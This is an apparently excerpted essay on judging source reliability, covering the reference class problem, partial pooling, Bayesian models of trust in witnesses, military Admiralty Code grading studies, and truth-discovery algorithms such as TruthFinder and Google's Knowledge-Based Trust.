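Michael Bishop argues that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the generality problem, so it is no special embarrassment for reliabilists. Conee (2013) replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that one version is specific to process reliabilism. Juan Comesaña has a more constructive reply, which *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* examines. He ties the relevant type of process to the belief's basis, the evidence on which the believer actually holds it. For a newspaper, this would mean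 sorting claims by whether they rest on minutes, a laboratory result or one resident's word. That seems a better guide to truth than sorting them by news desk, though a scorer often can't tell what a claim rests on, and someone must still decide how finely to divide the evidence. According to PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, it is still undecided whether any of the published responses succeeds.

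This puzzle is closely related to what statisticians call the reference class problem. They estimate the probability of a single event by counting how often similar events happened, so the estimate depends on which events they treat as similar. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem arises on every major interpretation of probability. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise finds that treating the probability as a degree of belief doesn't solve the problem, since we would still have to know which facts should constrain the belief.

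Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but often there is no single narrowest class. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) discuss a rodeo where most people got in without paying. Nine of the ten former boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout, and neither group contains the other, so we can't use Reichenbach's advice to decide whether the chance that he paid is 90 per cent or 67. The Mill Lane author's claims and the *Courier*'s claims about causes overlap in the same way. Narrow classes are also small, and a rate based on three Canadians is unreliable.

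### Mixing a short record with a longer one

Partial pooling, a standard statistical remedy for small groups, estimates a group's reliability by combining its own record with that of the larger group it belongs to. For example, a magazine's authors might be right 90 per cent of the time on average, while fact-checkers have checked five claims by one of them and found three true. Partial pooling would put that author's reliability somewhere between 60 per cent, the rate based on those five claims alone, and the magazine's average of 90 per cent, which ignores them.

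The usual model gives each author a long-run rate of their own and describes how those rates vary across the magazine with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Beta(18, 2) has an average of 18/20, or 90 per cent, and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. After $n$ checked claims, of which $k$ were true, the author's estimated rate is

$$\frac{18+k}{20+n}$$

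It is as if every author joined the magazine with 20 checked claims already on file, 18 of them true. The author with 3 correct out of 5 gets 21/25, or 0.84, while one with 120 correct out of 200 gets 138/220, or about 0.63. Both have been right 60 per cent of the time, but the author's own record makes up only a fifth of the first estimate and ten-elevenths of the second.

The number of imaginary claims, 20 here, depends on how much the magazine's authors differ in reliability. If they were nearly all alike, the right curve might be Beta(180, 20), and three correct claims out of five would lower the estimate only from 0.90 to 0.89. If they differed widely, the curve might be Beta(1.8, 0.2), and the same record would lower the estimate to 0.69. A designer therefore needs records for a fair number of authors before pooling any of them.

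An author with no record gets 0.90. Similarly, a website in its first week gets the average for websites like it. This seems better than automatic trust or doubt because the average is a measured rate. The system should still store how uncertain each estimate is. The standard deviation is about 7 points for the author with five checked claims and about 3 for the one with 200.

People seem to reason in a similar way. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) told participants that several sources had attended the same school, which had either an excellent or a poor reputation. The participants adjusted their trust in the sources appropriately. A patient would likewise trust her doctors less if she learned that they had all taken the same low-standard course.

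### Which groups to pool

Pooling still requires choosing which larger group to use. The author with three correct claims out of five writes for the magazine, but suppose she writes about the causes of outbreaks, and that writers on that subject are right only 60 per cent of the time across all publications. If their rates follow Beta(12, 8), her estimate is 15/25, or 0.60, instead of the 0.84 she gets when grouped with the magazine's writers. The choice of group matters most for people and websites with few checked claims. For the author with 200, it makes little difference, since the two groups give 0.60 and 0.63.

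A poor choice of grouping can make a score too low or too high. A careful reporter who joins a gossip site starts with the site's bad reputation, while a fabricator who joins a respected newspaper, as Jayson Blair did, benefits from the trust it has earned. Statisticians can fit a model that pools by publisher and topic together, and Knowledge-Based Trust, a system from Google researchers, automatically adjusts the size of its sources, but someone still has to supply the groupings these methods work from.

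When a system scores many claims, data can help its designers choose between groupings. Roth and Tolbert call a model consistent with a group if its average prediction for the group is close to the share of cases that turned out true. Two models can each be consistent with every group anyone has thought to test and still disagree about many individual cases, but those cases form a group that can also be tested. Suppose one model pools by publisher and another by topic, and the first gives 2,000 claims about a 90 per cent chance of being true while the second gives them about 60. Checkers sample those claims and find that 65 per cent are true. The publisher model's predictions are far too high for this group, so its designers can correct them, look for the next area of disagreement, and repeat. Roth and Tolbert draw on multicalibration, a technique from research on algorithmic fairness that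 makes a model consistent across many overlapping groups at once.

With enough data, two equally well-supported models can't keep disagreeing widely about a large share of claims, though Roth and Tolbert accept that they can still disagree about a single one. The procedure also requires claims whose truth someone has established. Establishing the truth is easy for vote counts and much harder for the causes of outbreaks.

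## What a claim says about its source

Readers judge a publisher by how plausible its claims are, even when nobody has checked them. Someone who finds a website that says the Earth is flat will trust its other pages less. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, describe a less clear-cut case. Anna believes that vaccinating children does not cause autism, and then sees a distant acquaintance say on social media that it does. She has reason to trust the acquaintance less. But if she had thought him reliable and wasn't certain of her own view, she also has reason to be a little less sure of it. Philosophers have built models of how much one report should change a person's opinion of the source and of the claim.

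### A perfect witness or a coin toss

One of the two most prominent models grew out of work on scientific instruments. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann asked how test results can support a hypothesis when the instrument may be faulty. They extended the approach to witnesses in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*.

In their model, a reliable source never makes a mistake. An unreliable source is a randomiser, which asserts a claim with a fixed probability $a$ whether the claim is true or false. If $a$ is 0.5, this is equivalent to tossing a coin. The reader doesn't know whether a source is reliable, and her trust in it is the probability she gives to its being reliable. The randomiser is a convenient stand-in for a source whose workings the reader knows nothing about, though few real sources answer at random.

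Suppose a reader's trust in a source is 0.7, and she considers a claim 10 per cent likely. In 1,000 such cases, the source is reliable in 700 and asserts the claim in the 70 of those where the claim is true. In the other 300, it tosses a coin and asserts the claim 150 times, 15 of them correctly. Of the 220 assertions in total, 85 are true and 70 come from a reliable source. After hearing the claim, the reader should therefore raise its probability from 10 per cent to about 39 per cent and lower her trust from 0.7 to about 0.32.

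If she had considered the claim 90 per cent likely, a reliable source would have asserted it 630 times and a randomiser 150 times. Of those 780 assertions, 765 would be true and 630 would come from a reliable source, so her belief in the claim would rise to about 98 per cent and her trust in the source to about 0.81.

In general, write $c$ for the probability of the claim before the report and $r$ for P(REL), the probability that the source is reliable. The updated values are

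$$P'(C)=\frac{c\,[r+(1-r)a]}{c\,[r+(1-r)a]+(1-c)(1-r)a}$$

$$P'(REL)=\frac{c\,r}{c\,r+(1-r)a}$$

Both equations assume that, before the report, the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source are independent. That is usually reasonable. For example, the effects of a vaccine can't change the character of Anna's acquaintance. Merdes and colleagues mention an exception, the claim that human beings suffer from confirmation bias, which if true would make any human source less reliable.

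The second equation implies that trust rises when $c$ is greater than $a$ and falls when $c$ is smaller, so even a plausible claim can lower trust in its source. A gossip site that prints almost anything might have an $a$ of 0.95, and it would lose a little trust by making a claim that is 90 per cent likely.

Detailed claims have a low $a$, because a randomiser would rarely guess the right detail. The eleven councillors in the *Courier*'s story could have split in twelve ways, so a source picking at random would print "7 to 4" only one time in twelve. If the minutes confirm that count, a reader's trust in the *Courier* should rise from 0.7 to about 0.97. Confirming a yes-or-no claim, where $a$ is 0.5, would raise it only to 0.82.

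### Sources that are usually wrong

A source that answers at random is useless, but a reader who knows that a source is always wrong can learn as much from it as from one that is always right. If a used-car dealer praises one of two cars, that may be a reason to buy the other. Bovens and Hartmann's basic model does not allow for such sources, but the other prominent model, which Olsson developed with Angere, does.

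In Olsson's model, a source can have any accuracy $x$ from 0 (always wrong) through 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right). The reader spreads her belief over these possibilities with a curve $\tau(x)$, and her trust is the curve's average, $m$. A report that the claim is true changes her belief and the curve as follows:

$$P'(C)=\frac{m\,c}{m\,c+(1-m)(1-c)}$$

$$\tau'(x)=\tau(x)\,\frac{x\,c+(1-x)(1-c)}{m\,c+(1-m)(1-c)}$$

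The first equation is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of $m/(1-m)$. The second gives more weight to accuracies that would have made the report likely, which are the low accuracies if the reader thinks the claim is probably false.

A reader who mildly trusts a source might start with the curve Beta(2, 1), which has an average of 0.67. The source then makes three unrelated claims, each of which she considers 10 per cent likely. The first report raises the probability of its claim to 18 per cent but lowers her trust to 0.55. The second raises its claim only to 12 per cent and lowers her trust to 0.45. She now thinks the source is more likely to be wrong than right, so the third report lowers the probability of its own claim from 10 per cent to about 8. Her trust has fallen this far although she hasn't found out whether any of the three claims was false.

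Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that a reader's starting opinions can determine whether a report supports a claim or undermines it. The Bovens and Hartmann model avoids this problem because it assumes that a source is at worst uninformative. If systematic liars are rare, a reader who assumes there are none may end up with more accurate beliefs than one who allows for them, because she never mistakes an honest source for a liar.

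### How people revise their trust

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people use a source to judge a claim and also use the claim to judge its source. In the first of five experiments, 99 people, mostly recruited through mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden, rated how convincing six claims were on a scale from 0 to 10. For one claim, some participants read that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and others read the more expected claim that drinking plenty of fluids is one. They then learned that the claim came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and rated it again. Reliable sources such as the nurse raised the ratings by an estimated 1.84 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72.

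In the second experiment, 131 people rated the sources instead, before and after hearing their claims. Expected claims raised a source's rating by 0.45 points and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12. The participants didn't know that the unexpected claims were false. In the first experiment, people had given such claims an average rating of 2.96 before learning who made them, which is low but well above zero.

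Collins and colleagues then repeated both experiments with two groups of 79 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Reliable sources raised belief by 2.23 points, unreliable ones lowered it by 1.73, and expected claims raised trust by 0.51. Unexpected claims lowered trust by only 0.2 points this time, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22. The repeat therefore leaves open whether sources lose trust by making surprising claims.

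The last experiment did not ask its 416 participants about reliability. They read that Michael had told someone about a cough remedy and later said that a new medicine, Fluentem, can prevent heart attacks and strokes. Participants rated only the second claim, which was the same for everyone. On average, it scored 0.64 points higher after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one, so people had apparently formed a view of the source without being asked to. The experiment also included a group that saw only the second claim, but its ratings were too close to the others' to show how much of the difference came from trust gained and how much from trust lost.

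Collins and colleagues found that unreliable sources made claims less convincing, rather than leaving them as convincing as before, and so conclude that people's behaviour fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's. I'd call the evidence only suggestive, because a person may find a claim less convincing when its only named support is poor, without thinking it less probable. Michael, a drug addict who recommends valium, also has an obvious motive, which is a reason to distrust that advice but not to believe the opposite of whatever he says.

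### Learning whom to trust from reports alone

People who revise their trust in this way may gain little from it. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that each received ten reports from one source, all about whether a single hypothesis was true. Some agents revised both their belief and their trust after every report, using either Olsson's equations or Bovens and Hartmann's. Others kept their trust fixed at 0.66. The source's true accuracy and the hypothesis's base rate each ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Merdes and colleagues ran each combination 1,000 times and measured an agent's error as the squared difference between its final belief and the truth.

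When the agents began with even odds on the hypothesis and trust of about two-thirds, all three kinds were about equally accurate, and updating trust made hardly any difference. All three failed badly when the source was usually wrong, even the agents using Olsson's model, which can represent a liar.

Suppose a hypothesis is true and a liar keeps saying it is false. An agent using Olsson's equations starts at even odds, so the first report leaves its trust in the source at 0.67, while its belief in the falsehood rises to 67 per cent. The second report agrees with what the agent now believes, so trust rises to 0.70 and belief to 80 per cent. After the third, trust is 0.75 and the agent is 90 per cent sure of something false. An honest source reporting a hypothesis that really was false would have produced the same reports and the same numbers, so no method of updating on the reports alone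 could distinguish the two cases.

In Olsson's model, an agent that starts with neutral trust in a source (exactly 0.5) learns nothing about the hypothesis from the source's report, because the report's likelihood ratio is 1.

Outside knowledge does help. When Merdes and colleagues gave the agents the true base rate, those using Olsson's model could detect some liars, because repeatedly denying things that are nearly always true is evidence of lying. This worked best when the base rate was close to 0 or 1, but the updating agents then relied so heavily on it that they almost ignored the reports. With highly reliable sources, the Olsson agents then did worse than both agents with fixed trust and Olsson agents without the base rate. Large errors also remained for many combinations in which the source was usually wrong.

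The simulations are a hard test because every report concerned the same hypothesis and the agents never learned the answer. A newspaper makes claims about many things, and some of them can be checked. The results show that a reader can learn little about a source without such checks, not that records of reliability are useless.

The simulated agents also take a shortcut by using each updated belief and trust score as the starting point for the next report, without storing how they arrived at them. But once a report has come in, the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source are no longer independent. If the claim turns out to be false, for example, the source can't have been a perfect witness. An agent that stores only two separate numbers loses this connection, and its conclusions depend on the order of the reports.

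In one example, the Bovens and Hartmann model starts with even odds on a claim, trust of 0.7 and $a$ at 0.5. If a source says "true, true, false" about the claim, the step-by-step method ends with a belief of 78 per cent and trust of 0.19. If it says "false, true, true", the results are 71 per cent and 0.41. An exact calculation gives trust of zero and a belief of 50 per cent for both sequences, because a perfect witness never contradicts itself.

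Merdes and colleagues object that a reader using the exact method doesn't really learn whom to trust either. She weighs all the reports on a hypothesis by her initial trust, and recalculating that trust afterwards doesn't change her belief in the hypothesis. The objection is weaker for publishers, because a reader can apply the trust she calculated from one story to the publisher's next story, on a different subject.

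### Judging sources by agreement

In these models, two careful readers who trust a newspaper equally can also come to disagree about it. Suppose one reader thinks it 90 per cent likely that the Mill Lane station caused the outbreak, another thinks it 10 per cent likely, and both have trust of 0.7 in the *Courier*. After reading its report that the station was the cause, they put the probability at 98 and 39 per cent, so their opinions of the station are closer than before. But by the Bovens and Hartmann equations, the first reader's trust in the *Courier* rises to 0.81 and the second's falls to 0.32. If the *Courier* next reports something that both considered an even bet, the first reader will be 90 per cent sure of it and the second only 66 per cent.

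In Olsson's model, once a reader's trust in a newspaper falls below one half, each of its reports pushes her further from the newspaper's view. Collins and colleagues note that simulated societies of agents using this model typically split into opposing camps. Someone reasons this way in politics when they conclude that climate change must be a lie because the other party says it is real.

Both *Courier* readers applied the rule correctly. Whether the second was right to trust the paper less depends on why she already doubted the claim. If she had seen hospital records showing that many patients never drank the water, the *Courier*'s report was a fair reason to think less of it. If she had only heard a rumour about the street fair, the report's conflict with that rumour was a poor reason to distrust the paper.

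Scoring sources by agreement also rewards the wrong publishers. A publisher that repeats what its readers already believe gains trust at little risk, while the first newspaper to report a surprising truth loses trust just when its report would be most useful. A program that scores publishers against claims it has stored as true would have the same problem, and any mistake in those claims would carry over to every publisher it scored.

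The safer method is to judge a source by claims that someone has independently shown to be true or false. Merdes and colleagues call this outcome-based estimation and give the example of pregnancy tests, whose makers can check the results against who turned out to be pregnant.

Even a record of checked claims can be manipulated. *From Unreliable Sources*, a paper on intelligence analysis, warns that an adversary can supply analysts with a stream of true but unimportant reports and then slip in one damaging falsehood. The falsehood would barely change the source's overall accuracy.

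### Grading the source and the report separately

The Admiralty Code, the military system behind grades such as A5, takes the opposite approach to the two models. Officers are supposed to grade the source without considering how plausible its latest report is, and the report without considering who made it. Sources are graded A (completely reliable), B (usually reliable), C (fairly reliable), D (not usually reliable) or E (unreliable). Reports are graded 1 (confirmed by other sources), 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true), 4 (doubtful) or 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the officer cannot judge.

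If officers follow these rules, they don't lower a good source's grade because its report is surprising, or rate a report as more plausible because its source is good. In practice, the two grades usually match. In 1968, Baker, McKendry and Mace examined reports from a US Army field exercise and found that fewer than half had any ratings. Of the ratings given, 87 per cent were matching pairs, such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74 per cent were B2.

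Some of that matching is to be expected because reliable sources make more true reports, so even two officers working separately would often give matching grades. The exercise may also have given officers little reason to vary their grades. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969), in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems*, say that the scenarios for such exercises rarely included ambiguous or deliberately deceptive data. But whatever the reason, a system in which three-quarters of reports get the same grade does little to separate good reports from bad ones. *From Unreliable Sources* cites another explanation, that B2 is the safest grade for an officer to give because it makes the report sound valuable without making the officer sound overconfident.

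Ringel and colleagues describe flow charts of yes-or-no questions to guide officers to the appropriate grades, but officers with the charts were no faster or more accurate than officers without them. The researchers concluded that intelligence staff didn't have time for the two-part system at all. In later work by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course gave a different answer from their school's about 15 per cent of the time for the source and 49 per cent for the information.

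Those studies concern the people who assign the grades. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, studied how people read them. The participants were 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, who completed the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. Another 12 officers attended both sessions, but Samet excluded them because some of their answers were incoherent. In one task, the captains estimated the probability that an enemy would attack their camp, given a report of the attack with each combination of grades. Their average answers, in per cent, were:

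| Grade of information | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (confirmed) | 96 | 92 | 87 | 81 | 75 |
| 2 (probably true) | 86 | 81 | 74 | 64 | 56 |
| 3 (possibly true) | 74 | 67 | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| 4 (doubtful) | 55 | 48 | 42 | 32 | 24 |
| 5 (improbable) | 38 | 31 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

A report dropped about 15 percentage points with one step down the information scale and about 7 with one step down the source scale. When the captains had to choose between a report with the better source and one with the better information grade, they chose the one with the better information grade about three times in four.

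Samet gave 37 captains one of a report's two grades, source reliability or accuracy, and asked them to guess the other. Only 10 treated the two scales as independent. The rest expected an A for reliability to come with a 1 for accuracy, and a C with a 3. Samet thought this reasonable, since without other information the best estimate of a report's accuracy is the reliability of its source.

The captains agreed closely on how to rank the combinations but not on what the words meant. Their probabilities for "fairly reliable", without any grade for the information, ranged from 40 to 80 per cent, as did those for "possibly true". An officer may write C3 to mean 45 per cent, while a reader takes it to mean 75 per cent.

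Fifty years later, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of grades, one for a source and one for its information, to 74 intelligence analysts from Canada and Britain and to 175 non-experts. Participants rated the information from 0 to 100 for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and how likely they would be to use it. A better grade for either the source or the information raised all four ratings. The information grade made more difference when the source was reliable, roughly as the Bayesian models would predict.

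When the source and information grades conflicted, participants' ratings depended on whether they were asked about accuracy or trustworthiness. Analysts judged information graded E1 somewhat more likely to be accurate than information graded A5, but milder conflicts, such as A3 against C1, made no clear difference. Non-experts' accuracy ratings showed no clear preference in any comparison. When asked how trustworthy the information was, analysts favoured the better source in all three comparisons and non-experts in two. Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's captains gave more weight to the information grade because they had a concrete report to think about, while the newer participants saw only the grades.

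Kelly and colleagues also asked for some ratings twice, to see whether people gave the same answer both times. An earlier study had found less consistent answers when the two grades conflicted. Using a different measure of consistency, Kelly and colleagues found the smallest errors for moderately conflicting grades, both in their new experiments and in a reanalysis of the earlier data. The earlier result probably came from how the researchers had scored the answers.

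### One probability or two grades

Samet proposed replacing the two grades with a single probability that the report is true, based on everything the analyst knows, including the source's record. Of the 37 captains, 24 said they couldn't really judge the source and the information independently, and 21 favoured a single scale.

The Admiralty Code doesn't give a commander the single probability she needs to decide whether to defend a camp. As *From Unreliable Sources* explains, the information grade works roughly like the probability of the claim before the report, and the source grade like the likelihood of the report. The code reports both grades but doesn't combine them, so each reader has to do that in her own way.

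The captains' answers for A5 show how much this can matter. They put the chance of the event at 86 per cent when they saw only an A, and at 21 per cent when they saw only a 5. If a source graded A is right 86 per cent of the time, whether or not an attack is coming, Bayes' rule raises 21 per cent to 62. The captains' average answer for A5 was 38 per cent. They may have given the source too little weight, or they may have assumed that whoever wrote the 5 had already taken the source's report into account. They can't tell from the grade whether that assumption is correct.

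The code's E rating is also ambiguous, because it covers both randomisers and liars. An analyst who had to give a probability instead would have to decide which of the two the source is.

Probabilities can also be checked, since about 70 per cent of the reports that an analyst rates at 70 per cent should turn out to be true. A rating of "fairly reliable" can't be checked this way until someone gives the phrase a number. Samet warned that raters might find it hard to assign probabilities this accurately and would need training and feedback.

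The best argument for keeping two grades is that an analyst may have to revise the first assessment. Suppose an analyst has rated two reports at 50 per cent. The first makes a claim that was 10 per cent probable beforehand and comes from a good source, with a likelihood ratio of 9. The second makes a claim that was already 50 per cent probable and comes from a source with a likelihood ratio of 1. If the service then discovers that both sources invented their reports without regard to the facts, the first claim should go back to 10 per cent and the second should stay at 50. An analyst who had kept only the final probabilities couldn't tell which one to change.

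A single number also makes it easy to count the source twice. A reader who raises a probability of 80 per cent because the source is good may be repeating an adjustment the analyst has already made. A service can make a similar error when it updates a source's record. If a report looks 80 per cent likely mainly because of its source, and the service credits the source with a success on that basis, it is treating the source's existing record as new evidence of reliability.

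Samet's proposal deals with part of this. The service would still keep a record of each source's reliability and revise it as evidence came in, perhaps with separate records for different kinds of information. It would also need to store each claim's probability before the report. People acting on a report could then see one probability, while analysts could see the numbers behind it and recalculate when one changed.

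Separate numbers would also make it easier to learn from failures. *From Unreliable Sources* describes intelligence services that believed implausible claims from trusted sources, such as the claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories. It also describes the opposite mistake in 1973, when Israeli intelligence held to its existing view and ignored human sources who warned that Egypt planned to attack. If the file contained only a final probability, an investigator couldn't tell whether the analysts had trusted a source too much or had started with the wrong base rate.

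## Estimating sources and claims together

A reader who has only one source, and can't check what it says, can't tell whether it is honest or lying consistently. When many sources answer the same questions, she can see which of them agree. Truth discovery is a family of algorithms that use this agreement to estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable.

Each estimate needs the other. A program can't weigh the sources without knowing which claims are true, and it can't judge the claims without knowing which sources to trust. It therefore starts with a guess, usually that all sources are equally reliable, and improves the guess in rounds. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, give an example in which three databases list the employers of five computer scientists:

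| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT |
| DeWitt | Microsoft | Microsoft | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington |

In the first round, each source gets one vote. This settles every employer except Carey's, which is a three-way tie. The program then scores each source by the share of the four settled questions on which it agrees with the winning answer. Source 1 agrees on all four, source 2 on three and source 3 on two. When the program votes again with these scores as weights, UC Irvine wins with 1, against 0.75 for AT&T and 0.5 for BEA. Rescoring on all five questions puts source 1 at 100 per cent, source 2 at 60 and source 3 at 40. Another vote changes nothing, so the program stops. All five answers are right, although the program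 was given no correct answers to start from.

TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin and colleagues introduced in 2007, was the first well-known algorithm of this kind. As *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) explains, it sets a source's trust to the average confidence in its claims, and it multiplies the sources' chances of error to find the chance that a claim is wrong. If three sources with a trust of 0.8 make a claim, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, so the claim gets a confidence of 99.2 per cent. If two equally trusted sources make a rival claim, that claim gets 96 per cent, even though the two claims can't both be true. The basic formula ignores the sources that disagree, but TruthFinder adjusts these figures afterwards, for instance by letting similar claims support each other.

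### The model behind Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied truth discovery to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. Search engines had mostly judged websites by outside signals such as PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it. Links measure popularity better than accuracy, so the team scored sites by whether their claims were correct.

The system works with claims that fit a simple form, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". It defines a source's accuracy, $A$, as the probability that its answer to a question is correct, so answering few questions does not lower $A$.

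The model assumes that each question has one true answer and $n$ false ones. A source gives the true answer with probability $A$, and its errors fall evenly on the false ones, so it gives any particular false answer with probability $(1-A)/n$. When a source gives an answer, the likelihood ratio for that answer against any one rival is therefore

$$\frac{A}{(1-A)/n}=\frac{nA}{1-A}$$

This calculation explains why the newspaper's lottery result was credible. For a source that is right 80 per cent of the time, the ratio is 44 for the *Courier*'s report of a council vote with twelve possible outcomes, but only 4 for a report naming one of two suspected causes of an outbreak.

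If the sources are independent, the program can multiply their ratios. In practice it adds logarithms, which comes to the same thing, so each source has a vote worth $\ln\frac{nA}{1-A}$. If $V(x)$ is the total vote for answer $x$, the probability that $x$ is true is

$$P(x)=\frac{e^{V(x)}}{\sum_{y}e^{V(y)}}$$

where the sum runs over all $n+1$ possible answers.

In the paper's example, four sites give Obama's nationality as USA and two give it as Kenya. Each site has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible false answers, so the ratio is 10 × 0.6 / 0.4, or 15, and each vote is worth ln 15, about 2.7. USA gets 15⁴, or 50,625, and Kenya gets 15², or 225. The other nine possible answers have no votes and get 1 each. Dividing by the total of 50,859 gives USA a probability of 0.995 and Kenya 0.004. A lead of two votes is decisive even though each site is wrong 40 per cent of the time, because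 independent sources would rarely make the same mistake.

The program then updates each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims. Suppose one of the Kenya sites also makes nine other claims, each with a probability of 0.995. Its accuracy rises from 0.6 to (9 × 0.995 + 0.004) / 10, or about 0.90, and its vote in the next round rises from 2.7 to about 4.5, despite one bad error among its ten claims.

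### Separating the website's errors from the reader's

Google used 16 programs, called extractors, to turn web text into claims, and they made far more mistakes than the websites did. One kind of extractor looks for phrases like "A, the president of B" and concludes that A's nationality is B, which is wrong if B is a company. A system that ignores such mistakes will count them against accurate websites.

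In a fuller version of the Obama example, five extractors process eight pages. Four pages give his nationality as USA, two give it as Kenya, and two don't mention it. Together the extractors report USA 12 times and Kenya 12 times, because the worst ones extract Kenya from pages that give USA or no nationality. An earlier Google model treated each pairing of a page with an extractor as a separate source, so it would rate the two answers as equally well supported.

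Knowledge-Based Trust first estimates which claims each page contains. It gives every extractor a chance $R$ of reporting a claim that is on the page and a chance $Q$ of reporting one that isn't. If an extractor reports a claim, that adds $\ln(R/Q)$ to the evidence that the page contains it. If the extractor doesn't report the claim, that adds $\ln\frac{1-R}{1-Q}$, which is strongly negative for an extractor that rarely misses anything. On one of the Kenya pages, a poor extractor reports USA, which adds 0.4. The other four extractors don't report it, which subtracts 9.8, so the estimated probability that the page gives USA is close to zero.

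When the program updates a source's accuracy, it weights each claim by the probability that the source really made it:

$$A=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,P_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that claim $i$ is on the page and $P_i$ is the probability that it is true. A false claim that is probably not on the page has little effect on the page's score. In each round, the program also improves its estimates of the extractors' rates by comparing their reports with its current estimates of which claims are on the pages.

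### Page, topic or website

The Google team wanted to score sources as finely as possible, since one page can be more accurate than another on the same site. But 74 per cent of pages yielded fewer than five claims, which is too few to estimate a page's accuracy. The team therefore set the size of each source according to the amount of data available, a method it calls split-and-merge.

The smallest source is one kind of claim on one page, such as the dates of birth on a single page of a website. If a source has fewer than five claims, the program merges it with claims of the same kind on the site's other pages. If there are still fewer than five, it merges them with everything else on the site. The program splits any source with more than 10,000 claims into random parts, but only to speed up the computation.

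In one example, a source can hold at most 500 claims, and a website has 1,000 pages that each make one claim of a different kind. Merging by page and then by kind leaves every source too small, so the program puts all 1,000 claims into one source for the whole website, then splits it into two halves of 500.

This scheme merges a page's dates of birth with those elsewhere on the site before merging them with the other claims on the page. The designers therefore treated a claim's topic as a better guide to its accuracy than the document it appears in, though they didn't test the opposite order. The method is cruder than partial pooling because it merges a source that has four claims with other sources, but scores a source that has five on those claims alone.

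Whether merging helped depended on how the program began. In some runs, every source started with an accuracy of 0.8. In others, the program set the starting values by checking each source's claims against Freebase, a database of known facts. The team measured the average squared difference between the probability the program gave a claim and the right answer (1 for true, 0 for false), along with the share of claims it could score at all:

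| Starting values | Split-and-merge | Squared error | Claims scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No | 0.105 | 84.9% |
| Default | Yes | 0.090 | 93.9% |
| From known facts | No | 0.054 | 86.4% |
| From known facts | Yes | 0.059 | 95.5% |

When sources start with default values, a source with two claims has almost nothing to distinguish it, so merging it with its neighbours helps. If known facts set each small source's starting value instead, merging averages away some of that information. Merging still let the program score about nine percentage points more of the claims in both cases.

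The starting values mattered much more than the merging. Without merging, starting values based on known facts cut the error roughly in half. That gain may be partly inflated, because Freebase also supplied many of the test's answers. The test counted a claim as false if Freebase had a different answer to the same question, so it could mark a website wrong for correctly naming a child missing from the database. But the result fits the earlier finding that agents learned little about their sources without outside knowledge.

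### What the scores picked out

The system drew on 2.8 billion claims extracted from more than 2 billion pages. It scored the 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, out of 26 million, that had at least five reliably extracted claims. Of those websites, 52 per cent scored above 0.8.

For 2,000 randomly chosen websites, the scores had almost no relation to PageRank. To check whether the new score was right where the two disagreed, the team sampled 100 websites that scored above 0.9 and examined ten claims from each. A website passed if at least nine of its ten claims were true, at least nine were correctly extracted, at least nine concerned the site's main topics, and enough were non-trivial. Of the 100, 85 passed, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5, so the method had found many accurate websites that few others linked to.

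None of the 15 sites failed because of false claims. Twelve had too many trivial claims, two were off topic and two had extraction errors; one site failed for two of these reasons. This is good evidence that the kind of claims the system can read are usually true on high-scoring sites. Since the team sampled only high scorers, it doesn't show how many accurate sites scored badly.

Of the 15 popular gossip websites the team also examined, 14 were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the median trust score was just above 0.8. A site in the bottom half could still have an estimated accuracy of nearly 80 per cent.

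The trivial claims are a more serious problem. One Hindi film website got much of its score from repeatedly stating that a film's language was Hindi. Such claims are true, but they are little evidence that the site gets release dates right and no evidence that its gossip is accurate. The team suggested giving less weight to answers that hardly vary and ignoring claims outside a site's main topics. Neither change would help with the *Courier*'s sentence about the outbreak, because the system reads only claims that fit its list of standard relations, such as nationality and date of birth.

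### When many sources make the same mistake

According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), most of these algorithms assume that a source is equally likely to be right about everything, and many assume that sources don't copy from each other. If sources are independent, their true claims tend to match and their false ones tend to differ, so agreement is evidence of truth.

But sources can share an error without copying each other. Suppose every website that is wrong about Obama's nationality relies on the same rumour and gives Kenya. The question then has only one plausible false answer, and a site whose accuracy is still 0.6 has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 15. If four sites give USA and two give Kenya, the probability of USA falls from 99.5 to 69 per cent.

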